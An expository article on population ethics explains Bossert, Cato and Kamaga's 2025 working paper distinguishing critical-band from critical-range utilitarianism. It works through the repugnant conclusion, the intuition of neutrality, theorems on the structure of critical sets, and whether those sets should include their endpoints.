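# Bossert, Cato and Kamaga's "The Structure of Critical Sets" in Population Ethics

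## The problem of adding people, and the critical-level answer

*The structure of critical sets* (2025) is a working paper in population ethics, the study of how to compare possible worlds in which different numbers of people live. Three economists wrote it: Walter Bossert, of the University of Montreal, and Susumu Cato and Kohei Kamaga, who both work at universities in Tokyo. The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, issued it as Working Paper 4-2025, in a version dated 13 March 2025. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga prove that critical-band utilitarianism and critical-range utilitarianism are different theories, though many writers have treated them as the same. Each theory is defined by an interval of well-being levels, but that interval need not be the set of levels at which adding a person makes the world neither better, nor worse, nor equally good.

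The interval was introduced to fix problems with critical-level utilitarianism, which has one fixed threshold. Economists had devised that theory to fix problems with total utilitarianism, the simplest view.

### Lives as numbers

In all these theories, *utility*, or well-being, is a number for how good a whole life is for the person who lives it. A *neutral life* is one that is as good for that person as a life without any experiences. John Broome's example, in *The Welfare Economics of Population* (1996), is a life spent entirely in a coma. By convention, a neutral life has utility zero, so a positive number means a life worth living. The theories don't specify what makes a life good, whether pleasure, achievement or getting what one wants. They require only that the numbers exist and can be compared between people.

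The numbers have to cover whole lives, because judging a single period by itself can seem to justify killing. *Quasi-orderings and population ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1996) gives an example. Yuriko and Bruno both live through a first period, Yuriko at 20 and Bruno at 5. In the second period, either both carry on as before or only Yuriko does. Someone who judged the second period by itself, by average utility, would prefer the world without Bruno (20 against 12.5), and so would seem to have a reason to kill him. Lifetime utilities remove this problem, because Bruno exists in both worlds and his life is better in the one where he goes on living. "Adding a person" therefore always means that somebody exists who would otherwise never have existed, which is a separate question from whether to kill someone who already exists.

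A population is a list of utilities, $u=(u_1,\dots,u_n)$, with one entry for each person who ever lives. Populations are compared only by these utilities, regardless of who has them. The main problem in this literature is how to compare $u$ with the longer list $(u,c)$, which adds one person at utility $c$ and leaves everyone else's utility unchanged.

In *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001) ask whether the *world* is better with an extra person in it, not whether existence is good for that person. People who do not exist have no interests, so it makes no sense to say that someone gains by coming into existence, even at a high utility.

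### Total utilitarianism and the repugnant conclusion

Total utilitarianism answers by addition. A population $u$ of $n$ people is at least as good as a population $v$ of $m$ people if and only if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{m}v_i .$$

Ten people at utility 50 have a total of 500. Five hundred and one people at utility 1 have a total of 501, so they are the better population, although each of their lives is barely better than a coma. At utility 0.01, 50,001 people would be enough. In general, $m$ people at a tiny positive level $\varepsilon$ are a better population than $n$ people at a high level $\xi$ whenever $m$ exceeds $n\xi/\varepsilon$. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the name *repugnant conclusion* to the claim that, for any population of excellent lives, some larger population of lives barely above neutral is better.

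Bossert and colleagues trace the trouble to total utilitarianism's *critical level*, the utility level at which adding a person makes a population neither better nor worse. That level is zero, the same as for a neutral life, so adding any life even slightly above neutral counts as an improvement, and enough of these slight improvements can outweigh any loss.

### Raising the bar

Blackorby and Donaldson (1984), in *Social criteria for evaluating population change*, proposed a family of theories that separate the two levels. Critical-level utilitarianism has a fixed critical level $\alpha$, which one subtracts from each person's utility before adding up:

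$$u \text{ is at least as good as } v \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_i-\alpha)\;\ge\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}(v_i-\alpha).$$

If $\alpha=0$, this is total utilitarianism. If the two populations have the same size, $\alpha$ cancels and the ranking depends only on total wellbeing, so the theory departs from total utilitarianism only when the populations differ in size.

With $\alpha=2$, the ten people at 50 in the example score $10\times 48=480$, while the 501 people at 1 score $501\times(-1)=-501$. Each further person at 1 lowers the score by another unit. Any positive $\alpha$ blocks the repugnant conclusion in this way, because lives between zero and $\alpha$ have a negative total no matter how many there are.

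A person at utility 1 has a life worth living, yet the theory oddly implies that the world would have been better, other things equal, had that person never existed. Once the person exists, every extra unit of utility is an improvement, so the theory gives no reason to cut the life short. The theory also ranks one person at 100 above two people at 50. The totals are equal, but with any positive $\alpha$ the critical level is subtracted only once for the single person and twice for the pair. Blackorby and colleagues see this ranking as a virtue, because they think it right to give weight to the fact that somebody lives at 100.

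The best argument for the theory starts from a general principle called *existence independence*: when people fare equally in both of two alternatives, neither their utilities nor their existence should affect which alternative is better. Blackorby and colleagues illustrate it with a family example from Parfit. A parent, whose utility is 6 either way, can spend some resources on a disabled child, who then has utility 5. Or the parent can leave that child at 0 and have a second child, who will have 6. Euclid, long dead, has the same utility in both cases. If we compare average utility, the better option depends on how well Euclid lived. If his utility was 4, the one-child option wins, 5 to 4; if it was −10, the two-child option wins, ½ to ⅓. It is hard to believe that Euclid's life should affect whether a parent has a second child. With a critical level of 2, the one-child option scores 7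 and the two-child option 6 before counting Euclid, who adds the same amount to both, whatever his life was like. Blackorby and colleagues also argue that members of a space colony that has lost all contact with Earth should be able to decide what is best for the colony without knowing how many people there are on Earth.

Existence independence implies that the critical level is the same for every population. Suppose that adding someone at level $c$ to a population $u$ gives an equally good population. By existence independence, the two populations remain equally good if any other population $v$ is added to both, and again if $u$ is then removed from both. So $v$ with an extra person at $c$ is as good as $v$ alone, which makes $c$ the critical level for $v$ too.

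Blackorby and colleagues assume that making someone better off at no cost to others is an improvement, that small changes in well-being do not cause sudden jumps in comparisons between populations of the same size, that it does not matter who has which level of well-being, and that for every population there is a level at which adding a person leaves it equally good. Together with existence independence, these assumptions leave only critical-level utilitarianism and variants that give extra weight to the badly off. This theorem improves on the 1984 derivation, which assumed a fixed level for all populations. Avoiding the repugnant conclusion then requires $\alpha$ to be positive. Blackorby and colleagues acknowledge that this leads to the so-called sadistic conclusion, on which some populations of miserable lives are better than some larger ones of lives worth living, but they consider it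 an acceptable drawback.

That is a strong case, but the last of its four assumptions is weak. The case gives no reason to believe that there is one level at which adding a person is exactly as good as adding no one.

### Broome's objection

Bossert and colleagues cite Broome's *The Value of Living* (1992) for the objection that a single critical level is difficult to identify and to justify. If $\alpha$ is low, a milder version of the repugnant conclusion returns for lives just above it. With $\alpha=2$, the ten people at 50 score 480, while 481 people at utility 3 score 481 and so rank higher. If $\alpha$ is high, one has to regret the existence of people with perfectly satisfactory lives.

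In the 1996 paper, Broome makes this objection in terms of sacrifices. Suppose a decent, unremarkable life has a utility of 30. If $\alpha$ is 2, adding a person at 30 raises the score by 28, so adding them would be better even if existing people had to give up almost 28 units of utility in total. If $\alpha$ is 40, the same life lowers the score by 10, and existing people ought to be willing to give up nearly 10 units to prevent it. Both conclusions seem wrong to Broome. Setting $\alpha$ at exactly 30 doesn't help much, because existing people should then make sacrifices to add a person at 31 and to avoid adding one at 29.

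Blackorby and colleagues, who defend the critical-level view, answer the first half of the objection. They do not find it unattractive that numbers can make up for quality above the critical level, provided the level is sensibly chosen. Following a suggestion from the philosopher James Griffin, they put it where people can appreciate beauty, love deeply and accomplish something beyond staying alive. They consider it a better outcome when more people live like that. But the higher the level is set to make this reply convincing, the stronger the second half of the objection becomes, and they concede that requiring a single level may be too demanding.

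### The intuition of neutrality

The objection reflects a view that Broome calls the *intuition of neutrality*, that over a wide range of utility levels, adding a person is neither good nor bad in itself. If a couple decides for a trivial reason not to have a child, few people think they have done anything wrong, even if the child would have had a good life and the couple would have neither gained nor lost. But if adding a good life made the world better, their decision would have left the world worse than it might have been, for no good reason.

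Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, finds the same attitude in how economists value road safety. People saved by safer roads go on to have children, and their descendants will together enjoy far more well-being than the people who were saved. Economists leave out all of the descendants' well-being when they value safety. This is weaker evidence than the example of the couple, because economists might leave descendants out for lack of data rather than from conviction, but it does suggest that hardly anyone sees the omission as a mistake.

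The intuition has limits. Everyone agrees that it is bad to create a life of nothing but pain, and some people think it is good to create a supremely happy one. Broome's claim is about a range of levels between these extremes, and he says explicitly in *Weighing Lives* (2004) that a single neutral level would not capture what we think.

"Neither good nor bad" does not mean "equally good". Suppose a couple might have a daughter, Ann, and that adding her at utility 1 and adding her at utility 2 were both exactly as good as not adding her. Then the world with Ann at 1 would be exactly as good as the world with Ann at 2, because things that are exactly as good as the same thing are exactly as good as each other. But the world with Ann at 2 is better, because both worlds contain the same people, Ann is better off at 2, and everyone else fares the same.

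So there can be at most one level at which adding a person is exactly as good as not adding them. Blackorby and colleagues point out that even one such level rules out a range of levels at which an addition is neither better nor worse. If adding Ann at 1 were exactly as good as not adding her, adding her at any higher level would be better, and adding her at any lower level would be worse.

Broome turns this into an argument that a range of critical levels requires some populations to be incomparable. Suppose instead that of any two populations, at least one is at least as good as the other. Adding Ann is surely not an improvement however low her utility, nor a change for the worse however high it is. Provided the ranking does not jump straight from worse to better as her utility rises, which is a mild condition, there must be a level in between at which adding her is equally good. A ranking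 that compares all populations therefore leads back to a single critical level.

### Populations that do not compare

Two populations are *non-comparable* when neither is at least as good as the other. Some authors say "incommensurable" instead. Broome (2005) illustrates the idea with Sartre's example of a student who must choose between staying in France with a mother who needs him and leaving to fight with the Free French. Plausibly, neither choice is better and the two are not equally good, since a small improvement to one would not make it better than the other.

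A *quasi-ordering* is a ranking that is reflexive (every population is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if $u$ is at least as good as $v$, and $v$ at least as good as $w$, then $u$ is at least as good as $w$), but may leave some pairs non-comparable. An ordering is a quasi-ordering in which every pair is comparable. A familiar quasi-ordering is "at least as good for everyone". If one policy leaves Ann at 5 and Ben at 3, and another leaves Ann at 3 and Ben at 5, the two are non-comparable because each is worse for one person.

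This removes the contradiction about Ann. The worlds with Ann at 1 and at 2 are each non-comparable to the world without her. Non-comparability, unlike equal goodness, is not transitive, so nothing follows about how the two worlds with Ann compare. The world with Ann at 2 can still be better than the one with Ann at 1, as it should be.

Blackorby and Donaldson took this approach in a comment on Broome's 1992 paper, replacing the fixed level $\alpha$ with an interval of levels. Critical-band and critical-range utilitarianism both developed from that change. Broome thought in 1996 that the approach offered the best hope for progress, but also that it could look like cheating, because it replaces equal goodness, which led to a contradiction, with a relation that is free of the rule that caused it. He held that this suspicion stands until somebody explains what it means for two worlds to be incomparable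 and what a person who has to choose between them ought to do.

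## Two interval theories that were taken for one

Different critical levels in an interval can rank the same two populations differently, so the interval alone doesn't determine a ranking. The usual solution is unanimity, which means comparing the populations by critical-level utilitarianism at every level in the interval and ranking them only if every level gives the same result. Thornley's *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term* gives an example that compares one person at utility 5 with three people at utility 2. The three people are better at a critical level of 0, by 6 to 5, but the single person is better at a critical level of 4, by 1 to −6. If the interval runs from 0 to 4, the two populations are therefore non-comparable.

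"Agree" could mean here either that one population is at least as good as the other at every level, or that it is better at every level. The difference seems minor, and for almost thirty years economists and philosophers treated the two versions as interchangeable.

### The two definitions

Critical-band utilitarianism uses "at least as good". Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson developed it from 1996 on, at first under the name "incomplete critical-level utilitarianism", and later borrowed the word "band" from Broome. Let $Q$, the critical band, be an interval that contains more than one number and has finite endpoints. If $u$ and $v$ have the same size, $u$ is at least as good as $v$ if and only if $\sum u_i\ge\sum v_i$. If their sizes $n$ and $m$ differ,

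$$u \text{ is at least as good as } v \iff \sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_i-c)\;\ge\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}(v_i-c)\quad\text{for all } c\in Q.$$

Critical-range utilitarianism has the same rule for populations of the same size. For different sizes it has a strict inequality, and $Q$ is now the critical range:

$$u \text{ is at least as good as } v \iff \sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_i-c)\;>\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}(v_i-c)\quad\text{for all } c\in Q.$$

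Bossert and colleagues stress that the two names refer only to the inequality. Any interval that can serve as a band can also serve as a range.

The condition for "at least as good" can use a strict inequality because populations of different sizes are never equally good in either theory. To be equally good, they would need equal scores at every level in $Q$. But if their scores are equal at one level, raising the level by one unit lowers one population's score by $n$ and the other's by $m$, which makes them unequal. So either one population is better than the other or the two are non-comparable.

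Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, states the theory in two clauses and calls it neutral-range utilitarianism. One population is better than another if it is better at every level in the range, and two populations are equally good if they are equally good at every level. Bossert and colleagues prove that these clauses give the same ranking as the strict formula, provided the range has more than one level. With a single level, Rabinowicz's clauses would reduce to critical-level utilitarianism, whereas the strict formula would make populations of different sizes non-comparable whenever critical-level utilitarianism ranks them as equally good.

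### What the gap means

Broome had asked what it is for two populations to be non-comparable, and neither formula explains this. On Rabinowicz's account, one thing is better than another if people ought to prefer it, and two things are *on a par*, a term he takes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, if it is permissible to prefer either one. Each level in the range gives one permissible way of ranking worlds. Some people might welcome new lives only above utility 1, others only above utility 3, and neither group need be mistaken. It is also permissible to be more cautious and have no preference between two worlds when the levels in some stretch of the range rank them differently. Thornley's single person and trio are on a par in this sense, and the explanation doesn't need a clash of different values like the one Sartre's student faced.

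Broome objected that opposite preferences are permissible in matters of taste, but that the value of a world is a moral matter. Qizilbash, in *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality*, answers on Rabinowicz's behalf that public morality may require some preferences but none about whether an extra person exists. This position is coherent, but it comes close to restating the intuition of neutrality, so it will mostly appeal to people who already have that intuition.

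Qizilbash also defends a different account, on which parity is a rough kind of equality. An excellent French meal may be neither better nor worse than an excellent Italian one. The two are not exactly equal, because a slight improvement to the French meal would not make it better than the Italian one, though a significant improvement would. Similarly, adding a person with a merely satisfactory life is on a par with not adding them, while adding someone who flourishes is an improvement. Broome objects that this makes the neutral range too narrow, since most people think that a wide range of lives is neutral. Qizilbash replies that "merely satisfactory" covers a wide variety of lives.

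Broome's later view, in *Weighing Lives*, is that there is only one critical level, but its location is vague. On this view, the interval contains the candidates for that level. If different candidates imply different rankings of two populations, it is indeterminate which population is better.

Thornley treats these readings as interchangeable for most purposes, and they nearly are for comparing two populations, but they give different verdicts when there are three. Blackorby and colleagues compare two people at 140, three people at 99 and four people at 80, with an interval from 0 to 30. Every pair is non-comparable. The four people have the highest score at critical levels below 20, the two people have the highest score above 20, and those two populations tie at 20, so the three people never come first. If non-comparability is a real relation between populations, neither alternative is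 better than the three people at 99. On Broome's reading, it is definitely true that at least one alternative is better, although there is no definite answer as to which.

### One endpoint decides

Whichever reading is right, the band and the range give different rankings only in special cases, and some algebra shows which. Write $D(c)$ for the score of $u$ minus the score of $v$ at critical level $c$:

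$$D(c)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_i-c)-\sum_{i=1}^{m}(v_i-c)=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i-\sum_{i=1}^{m}v_i\Big)-(n-m)\,c.$$

This is a straight line in $c$ with slope $-(n-m)$. If $u$ is the larger population, the slope is negative, because a higher critical level lowers the value of $u$ more than that of $v$. So $u$ compares least favorably with $v$ at the upper endpoint of the interval, and checking that endpoint is enough to tell whether $u$ is better.

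If $D$ is positive at the upper endpoint, it is positive at every lower level too, and both theories rank $u$ above $v$. If $D$ is negative there, it is also negative just below, inside the interval, so neither theory ranks $u$ above $v$, even if the interval excludes the endpoint. The remaining possibility is that $D$ is zero at the upper endpoint and positive everywhere below it. Then $u$ is at least as good as $v$ at every level, so critical-band utilitarianism ranks $u$ above $v$. Critical-range utilitarianism requires $u$ to be better at every level in the range, so it does not rank $u$ above $v$ if the range contains its upper endpoint.

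For the smaller population $v$ to be better, $D$ has to be negative throughout the critical range. Since $D$ is highest at the lower endpoint, that endpoint is decisive. The two theories can therefore disagree only when the populations tie at the decisive endpoint and the critical range contains it.

Thornley's populations show how narrow this difference is. The trio's score minus the single person's is $1-2c$, which is zero at $c=\tfrac12$. If the interval runs from 0 to ½, including both ends, critical-band utilitarianism ranks the trio higher, while critical-range utilitarianism leaves the two populations non-comparable. Both theories rank the trio higher if the single person's utility is 4.99 instead of 5, and both leave the populations non-comparable if it is 5.01.

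### The theorems

The first theorem of Bossert and colleagues restates critical-band utilitarianism in these terms. A larger population $u$ is at least as good as a smaller population $v$ if and only if it is strictly better at the lower endpoint and at every level between the endpoints, and at least as good at the upper endpoint. If $u$ is the smaller population, the conditions at the endpoints are swapped. The proof is by contradiction: if the larger population were only as good as the smaller one at some level below the upper endpoint, it would be worse at a slightly higher level, which also lies in the band. The condition refers to both endpoints even when the band contains neither.

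It follows that the open, closed and two half-open bands between any two endpoints all give the same ranking (Theorem 2). Removing an endpoint could change the ranking only if a population fell short at that endpoint and nowhere else in the band. This can't happen, because a straight line that is positive everywhere between the endpoints can't be negative at one of them.

We can find the critical set by adding one person at utility $d$. Everyone else's utility cancels, so $D(c)=d-c$ whatever the original population was. With a closed band from 0 to 2 and a new person at 2, the difference $2-c$ is never negative in the band, so the larger population is at least as good. The original population is not at least as good as the larger one, because the difference is positive at $c=0$. Adding a person at 2 is therefore an improvement, although 2 belongs to the band. Adding a person at 0 makes things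 worse, because $-c$ is never positive in the band and is negative at $c=2$. The critical set is the open interval between 0 and 2 whether the band is open or closed, so choosing a closed band does not make additions at 0 and 2 non-comparable.

By contrast, a critical range always equals its critical set (Theorem 3). If $d$ lies in the range, then $c=d$ gives a tie, so neither population is better at every level. If $d$ lies outside the range, it lies either above or below the whole range, because an interval has no gaps. The addition is then better at every level or worse at every level.

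With endpoints 0 and 2, the results of adding one person are as follows.

| Theory and interval | Person added at 0 | Person added at 1 | Person added at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical band, all four kinds | worse | non-comparable | better |
| Critical range, open | worse | non-comparable | better |
| Critical range containing 0 but not 2 | non-comparable | non-comparable | better |
| Critical range containing 2 but not 0 | worse | non-comparable | non-comparable |
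| Critical range, closed | non-comparable | non-comparable | non-comparable |

The eight definitions therefore give only four distinct theories, since the open range coincides with all four bands. Corollary 1 orders these theories by how many pairs of populations they rank. The closed range ranks the fewest. Each half-open range ranks every pair that the closed range does and some others, and the open range ranks more still. Neither half-open range ranks all the pairs that the other does, since one ranks additions at 0 and the other ranks additions at 2. No two of the theories rank a pair in opposite directions, so they differ only in which pairs they leave unranked.

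The differences also matter when more than one person is added. Blackorby and colleagues point out that adding two people is as good as adding two others who each have the first pair's average utility. Adding one person at 1 and another at 3 is therefore an improvement for every band from 0 to 2, but under the closed range the result is non-comparable with the original population. Bossert and colleagues add that all their results hold for prioritarian versions of the theories, which give extra weight to people with low utility.

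### How the two came to be equated

The confusion goes back to the 1996 paper that Bossert wrote with Blackorby and Donaldson. Its introduction and conclusion both define the theory by the rule that one state is better than another if it is better at every critical level in the interval. The main theorem begins the same way, with strict inequalities, but after the words "that is" it restates the rule as a formula for "at least as good" with a weak inequality, as though the two statements were equivalent.

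The strict and weak formulas are not equivalent under the paper's own definitions. Blackorby and colleagues define the interval as the set of levels at which an added person leaves the two populations unranked, and they allow it to be open, closed or half-open. If it is the closed interval from 0 to 2, adding a person at 2 must leave the populations unranked. The strict formula gives that result, but the weak formula makes the addition an improvement. The proof in the paper's appendix supports the strict formula, since it shows that a tie at any level in the interval leaves two populations of different sizes unranked. So the 1996 axioms lead to what is now called critical-range utilitarianism, while the formula at the end of the theorem defines critical-band utilitarianism. Bossert and colleagues don't go quite so far. They trace the ambiguity to the 1996 paper's mixed wording and use the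 weak formula to define the theory that came out of it.

Later writers also confused the two theories. Rabinowicz described his own theory as "formally identical" to the one in the 1996 paper, but with a different philosophical interpretation. He made the same claim in a 2022 handbook chapter, which Bossert and colleagues quote. The claim is true of the strict formula in the 1996 paper, but true of the weak one only if the interval is open. Bossert and colleagues also list Qizilbash, Johan Gustafsson and Williamson (2021, *A New Argument Against Critical-Level Utilitarianism*) among those who credited critical-range utilitarianism to Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson.

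A related mistake is to assume that every level in a critical band leads to non-comparability. Qizilbash makes it in a 2018 summary of critical-band utilitarianism, which says that if somebody is added at a level in the interval, the worlds with and without that person are "not ranked", a phrase from the 2005 book by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson. That is true only of levels strictly between the endpoints.

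Thornley's terms can also confuse anyone who reads this literature side by side. In both *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* and the paper on biographical identity, a "critical-range view" ranks one population as at least as good as another if its value is at least as great at every level. Bossert and colleagues call this critical-band utilitarianism. Thornley uses "critical-set views" for the class of theories made up of critical-level and critical-range views, not for a set of utility levels.

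Thornley also uses "critical set", but defines it as the set of levels at which an extra life makes a population neither better nor worse. A single critical level belongs to that set, because adding a life at that level leaves the population equally good. Bossert and colleagues include only levels that lead to non-comparability, so on their definition critical-level utilitarianism has an empty critical set. Thornley's definitions also conflict with each other at the endpoints of the set. One example in the earlier paper is a closed critical set from 1 to 2. If the test is "at least as great", adding a life at 2 makes a population better, so 2 should not be in the set.

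### Whether ties matter

The difference between the two theories is unlikely to affect any practical decision. Utility can take any real value, so an exact tie at an endpoint is a coincidence, and the smallest change in anyone's life removes it. Rabinowicz and Qizilbash also both allow the boundaries of the range to be vague. If the boundaries are vague, the two theories still differ however the boundaries are made precise, but there is no particular life about which they definitely disagree.

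At least one tie is more than a coincidence. Rabinowicz argues that the range can't start below zero, since adding a life that is worse than non-existence for the person living it would make the world worse. He also sees strong pressure to start it exactly at zero, because it seems harsh to say that adding lives barely worth living makes the world worse. If the range does start at zero, the two theories can disagree about adding a person who spends their entire life in a coma, without any experiences and therefore at utility zero. Under critical-band utilitarianism, adding this person makes the world worse. Under critical-range utilitarianism with zero in the range, the worlds with and without this person are non-comparable. Rabinowicz refers to the "minimum" of the range, and a set contains its minimum, so if we take that word literally, no critical band can reproduce his theory.

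His account of parity doesn't quite fit this case either. No level in the range makes it better to add the comatose person, and level zero makes it neutral. So one may prefer the world without that person or be indifferent, but one may not prefer the world with them. The two worlds are non-comparable but not on a par, so parity alone does not explain every gap in the ranking.

Bossert and colleagues defend the distinction on more general grounds. If adding a person at some level leads to non-comparability, they ask, does the same hold at a level very close to it? The answer depends on whether the critical set contains its endpoints. Critical-band utilitarianism allows only one answer because its critical set is always open, so anyone who thinks the endpoints belong in the set has to use critical-range utilitarianism. People who took the two theories to be one could not see that they had this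 choice.

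## Whether the critical set should include its endpoints

Critical-band and critical-range utilitarianism are both defined using an interval. Another theory could conceivably have a critical set with gaps, so that adding a person at level 1 is an improvement but additions at ½ and 1½ are non-comparable. Bossert and colleagues show that very weak assumptions rule this out.

### Why there are no gaps

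Their main assumption is *monotonicity*. If populations $u$ and $v$ are the same size, and every entry in $u$ is at least as high as the matching entry in $v$, with at least one higher, then $u$ is at least as good as $v$. An earlier version of the result, by Blackorby and colleagues, used the strong Pareto principle, which requires $u$ to be *better*. Because monotonicity is weaker, the new result covers more theories. For example, one view that goes back to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt counts how many people have enough. If everyone gains but nobody crosses that threshold, the count stays the same, so this view violates strong Pareto but satisfies monotonicity.

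Theorem 4 says that if a transitive ranking satisfies monotonicity and its critical set has at least two members, the set is an interval. To prove it, let $a$ and $b$ be members with $a<b$, and suppose that some level $c$ between them is not a member. Then $(u,c)$ and $u$ are comparable, which leaves two cases:

- If $(u,c)$ is at least as good as $u$, then so is $(u,b)$, because $(u,b)$ is at least as good as $(u,c)$ by monotonicity. But $b$ is in the critical set, so $(u,b)$ and $u$ can't be comparable.
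- If $u$ is at least as good as $(u,c)$, then it is also at least as good as $(u,a)$, which contradicts the membership of $a$.

So an improvement at 1 would make the addition at 1½ at least as good as no addition. The assumption that the set has two members comes from the intuition of neutrality, not from the theorem.

Bossert and colleagues need another axiom, the *existence of comparable pairs*, to ensure that the interval has finite endpoints. It requires that for every population $u$ there is a level $a$ low enough that $u$ is at least as good as $(u,a)$, and a level $b$ high enough that $(u,b)$ is at least as good as $u$. By monotonicity and transitivity, what holds at $b$ holds at every higher level, so the critical set lies entirely below $b$ and, by the same reasoning, entirely above $a$ (Theorem 5).

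Bossert and colleagues take the axiom from Broome's 2009 reply to Rabinowicz, which allows that it is "perhaps a good thing to add a person whose life would be wonderful". The "perhaps" matters because, although hardly anyone denies that adding a sufficiently bad life makes the world worse, some people deny that adding a sufficiently good one makes it better. Rabinowicz recalls Jan Narveson's slogan that we favor making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Taken literally, the slogan implies a critical set with no upper bound. Theorem 4 applies to that view, but Theorem 5 does not.

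### One set for every population

Both theorems refer to *the* critical set, which assumes that the set is the same for every starting population. Existence independence ensures that it is, because adding the same people to two populations, or removing them from both, never changes how the two compare. A companion paper, *Population ethics with thresholds* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2025), proves this with the same steps that establish a single critical level for all populations in critical-level utilitarianism. Adding $v$ to both sides of the comparison between $(u,c)$ and $u$, then removing $u$ from both, leaves the comparison between $(v,c)$ and $v$, so $c$ is in the critical set of $u$ exactly when it is in the critical set of $v$.

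Without existence independence, each population would still have an interval, because the proof of Theorem 4 deals with one population at a time. But the interval could vary with the circumstances of existing people, as the critical level does in average utilitarianism, where it equals their average utility. The interval theories don't have this problem, because the scores of people who fare equally in both populations cancel.

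### The argument for an open set

None of these axioms determines whether the endpoints belong to the set. Bossert and colleagues first set aside half-open sets because they think the asymmetry makes the theories less plausible. They offer no further reason. A symmetry axiom in the companion paper also excludes these sets. It requires that there be a level $\alpha$ such that, if a level belongs to the set, so does the level equally far from $\alpha$ on the other side. The other axioms don't imply this one, since a critical range from 1 to 2 that contains 2 but not 1 satisfies all of them.

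Bossert, Cato and Kamaga's case for open sets over closed ones rests on the intuition that if adding a person at some level has no positive or negative value in itself, then neither does adding a person at a level very close to it. A closed set from 0 to 2 violates this, because adding a person at 2 has no positive or negative value, but adding one at any higher level, however close to 2, is an improvement. In an open set, all levels close enough to a member are also members. If the set from 0 to 2 is open, for example, it contains 1.999 and every level less than 0.001 away from it. Bossert and colleagues state the requirement using sequences. If levels $c_1,c_2,\dots$ converge to a member $c$, then all of them from some point on should be members, which is equivalent to the set being open. They call the requirement "arguably" plausible and conclude that critical-band utilitarianism is the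 most appealing of the theories they examine.

The distance that counts as "very close" has to shrink to zero near the endpoint. If it were fixed at, say, 0.01, then a set containing 1 would also contain 1.01, then 1.02, and eventually every level, however wonderful the life. But if the distance shrinks, an open set also separates near neighbors. When the upper endpoint is 2, for example, adding a person at 1.999999 is non-comparable and adding one at 2 is an improvement. So anyone who liked the intuition because such tiny differences in a life shouldn't matter has no more reason to accept the open set than the closed one.

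### The same argument in reverse

It is equally natural to think that if adding a person at some level makes the world better, then so does adding one at a very slightly lower level. Likewise, if adding a person makes the world worse, then so does adding one who is very slightly better off. The open set from 0 to 2 violates both principles. For example, it implies that adding a person at 2 is an improvement but adding one at any lower level is not. Under the closed set, adding a person is an improvement only at levels above 2, and just below each of those levels are others that are also above 2.

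No critical set with an upper endpoint $s$ can satisfy both intuitions. If $s$ belongs to the set, then levels just above it don't, and the intuition about neutral additions fails. If $s$ doesn't belong to the set, then adding a person at $s$ is an improvement but adding one just below is not, and the intuition about improvements fails. The working paper doesn't discuss the second intuition, so it gives no reason to prefer the first.

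The companion paper states both options in its closing remarks, as conditions on a ranking, but doesn't choose between them. If the levels at which an addition is an improvement must form an open set, the critical set is closed. If they must form a closed set, so that the limit of a sequence of improvements is itself an improvement, the critical set is open. Bossert and colleagues say that the same condition could be imposed instead on the levels at which an addition makes things worse. That relies on their symmetry axiom, because a condition on improvements directly settles only the upper end. Without symmetry, one could apply one condition at the top and the other at the bottom, and get a half-open set.

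The conflict doesn't arise in critical-level utilitarianism, because an addition at the critical level $\alpha$ is exactly as good as no addition. The levels at which an addition is better are those above $\alpha$, which form an open set, and the levels at which it is at least as good also include $\alpha$, which makes that set closed. With a range of non-comparable levels, there are no ties, so an addition is better at exactly the levels where it is at least as good, and this set can't be both open and closed.

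### Schmeidler's theorem

Economists have known a general form of this conflict for more than fifty years. Schmeidler (1971), in *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations*, considered rankings on a *connected* space, meaning one that does not split into two non-empty open parts. The real line is connected. Suppose that a reflexive and transitive ranking puts at least one thing strictly above another and meets two continuity conditions:

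- For every $x$, the things at least as good as $x$ form a closed set, and so do the things that $x$ is at least as good as.
- For every $x$, the things strictly better than $x$ form an open set, and so do the things strictly worse.

Then the ranking is complete, so it leaves no two things non-comparable.

Giarlotta and Watson (2020), in *A bi-preference interplay between transitivity and completeness*, separate the proof into a fact about order and a fact about topology. For the central step, suppose that $v$ and $w$ are non-comparable and both better than some $y$. Let $S$ contain everything worse than both, and let $T$ contain everything that both are at least as good as. These are the same set, because if something in $T$ were exactly as good as $v$, then $w$ would be at least as good as $v$ and the two would be comparable. The same holds with $v$ and $w$ exchanged. But $S$ is open and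 $T$ is closed, and in a connected space only the empty set and the whole space are both. This set is neither, since it contains $y$ but not $v$. The rest of the proof shows that there is always either such a $y$ or something better than both $v$ and $w$, in which case the same argument works with the order reversed.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to the set of all populations because that set is not connected. There is no gradual way to get from two people to three. *Connected Incomplete Preferences* reports a converse by Khan and Uyanık, which is that if a space is not connected, some incomplete ranking of it meets both conditions.

 

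The companion paper gives an example of such a ranking. It compares populations of the same size by total utility and never compares populations of different sizes, so its critical set is the whole real line, which is both open and closed. The conflict returns if the critical set has even one endpoint. If both conditions held and there were no ties, then for a fixed $u$, the utility levels at which adding one person is an improvement would form a set that is both open and closed on the real line. Either every addition would then be an improvement or none would, and the existence of comparable pairs rules out both.

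In a passage quoted in Khan and Uyanık's *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences* (2018), Schmeidler wrote that topological conditions, unlike order properties such as transitivity, have no intuitive meaning in the behavioral sciences, and that researchers assume them only to be able to use certain mathematical tools. If that is also true in ethics, neither intuition about closeness should decide whether the critical set includes its endpoints.

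Economists who want incomplete rankings have sometimes kept one condition and sometimes the other. *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (2021) explains that Schmeidler's own 1969 model of consumers with incomplete preferences assumes only that strict preference has open sets. This corresponds to a closed critical set. Other economists rank $x$ at least as high as $y$ when every function in some family gives $x$ at least as high a value. Critical-band utilitarianism has this form, with one function for each critical level, and its critical set is open. These economists were modeling choice, so their work shows that both options are workable, but not which is right about the value of lives.

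### Adding a neutral life

If the critical set is an interval starting at zero, where Rabinowicz is inclined to put its lower end, adding a neutral life makes the world worse when the set is open, but not when it is closed.

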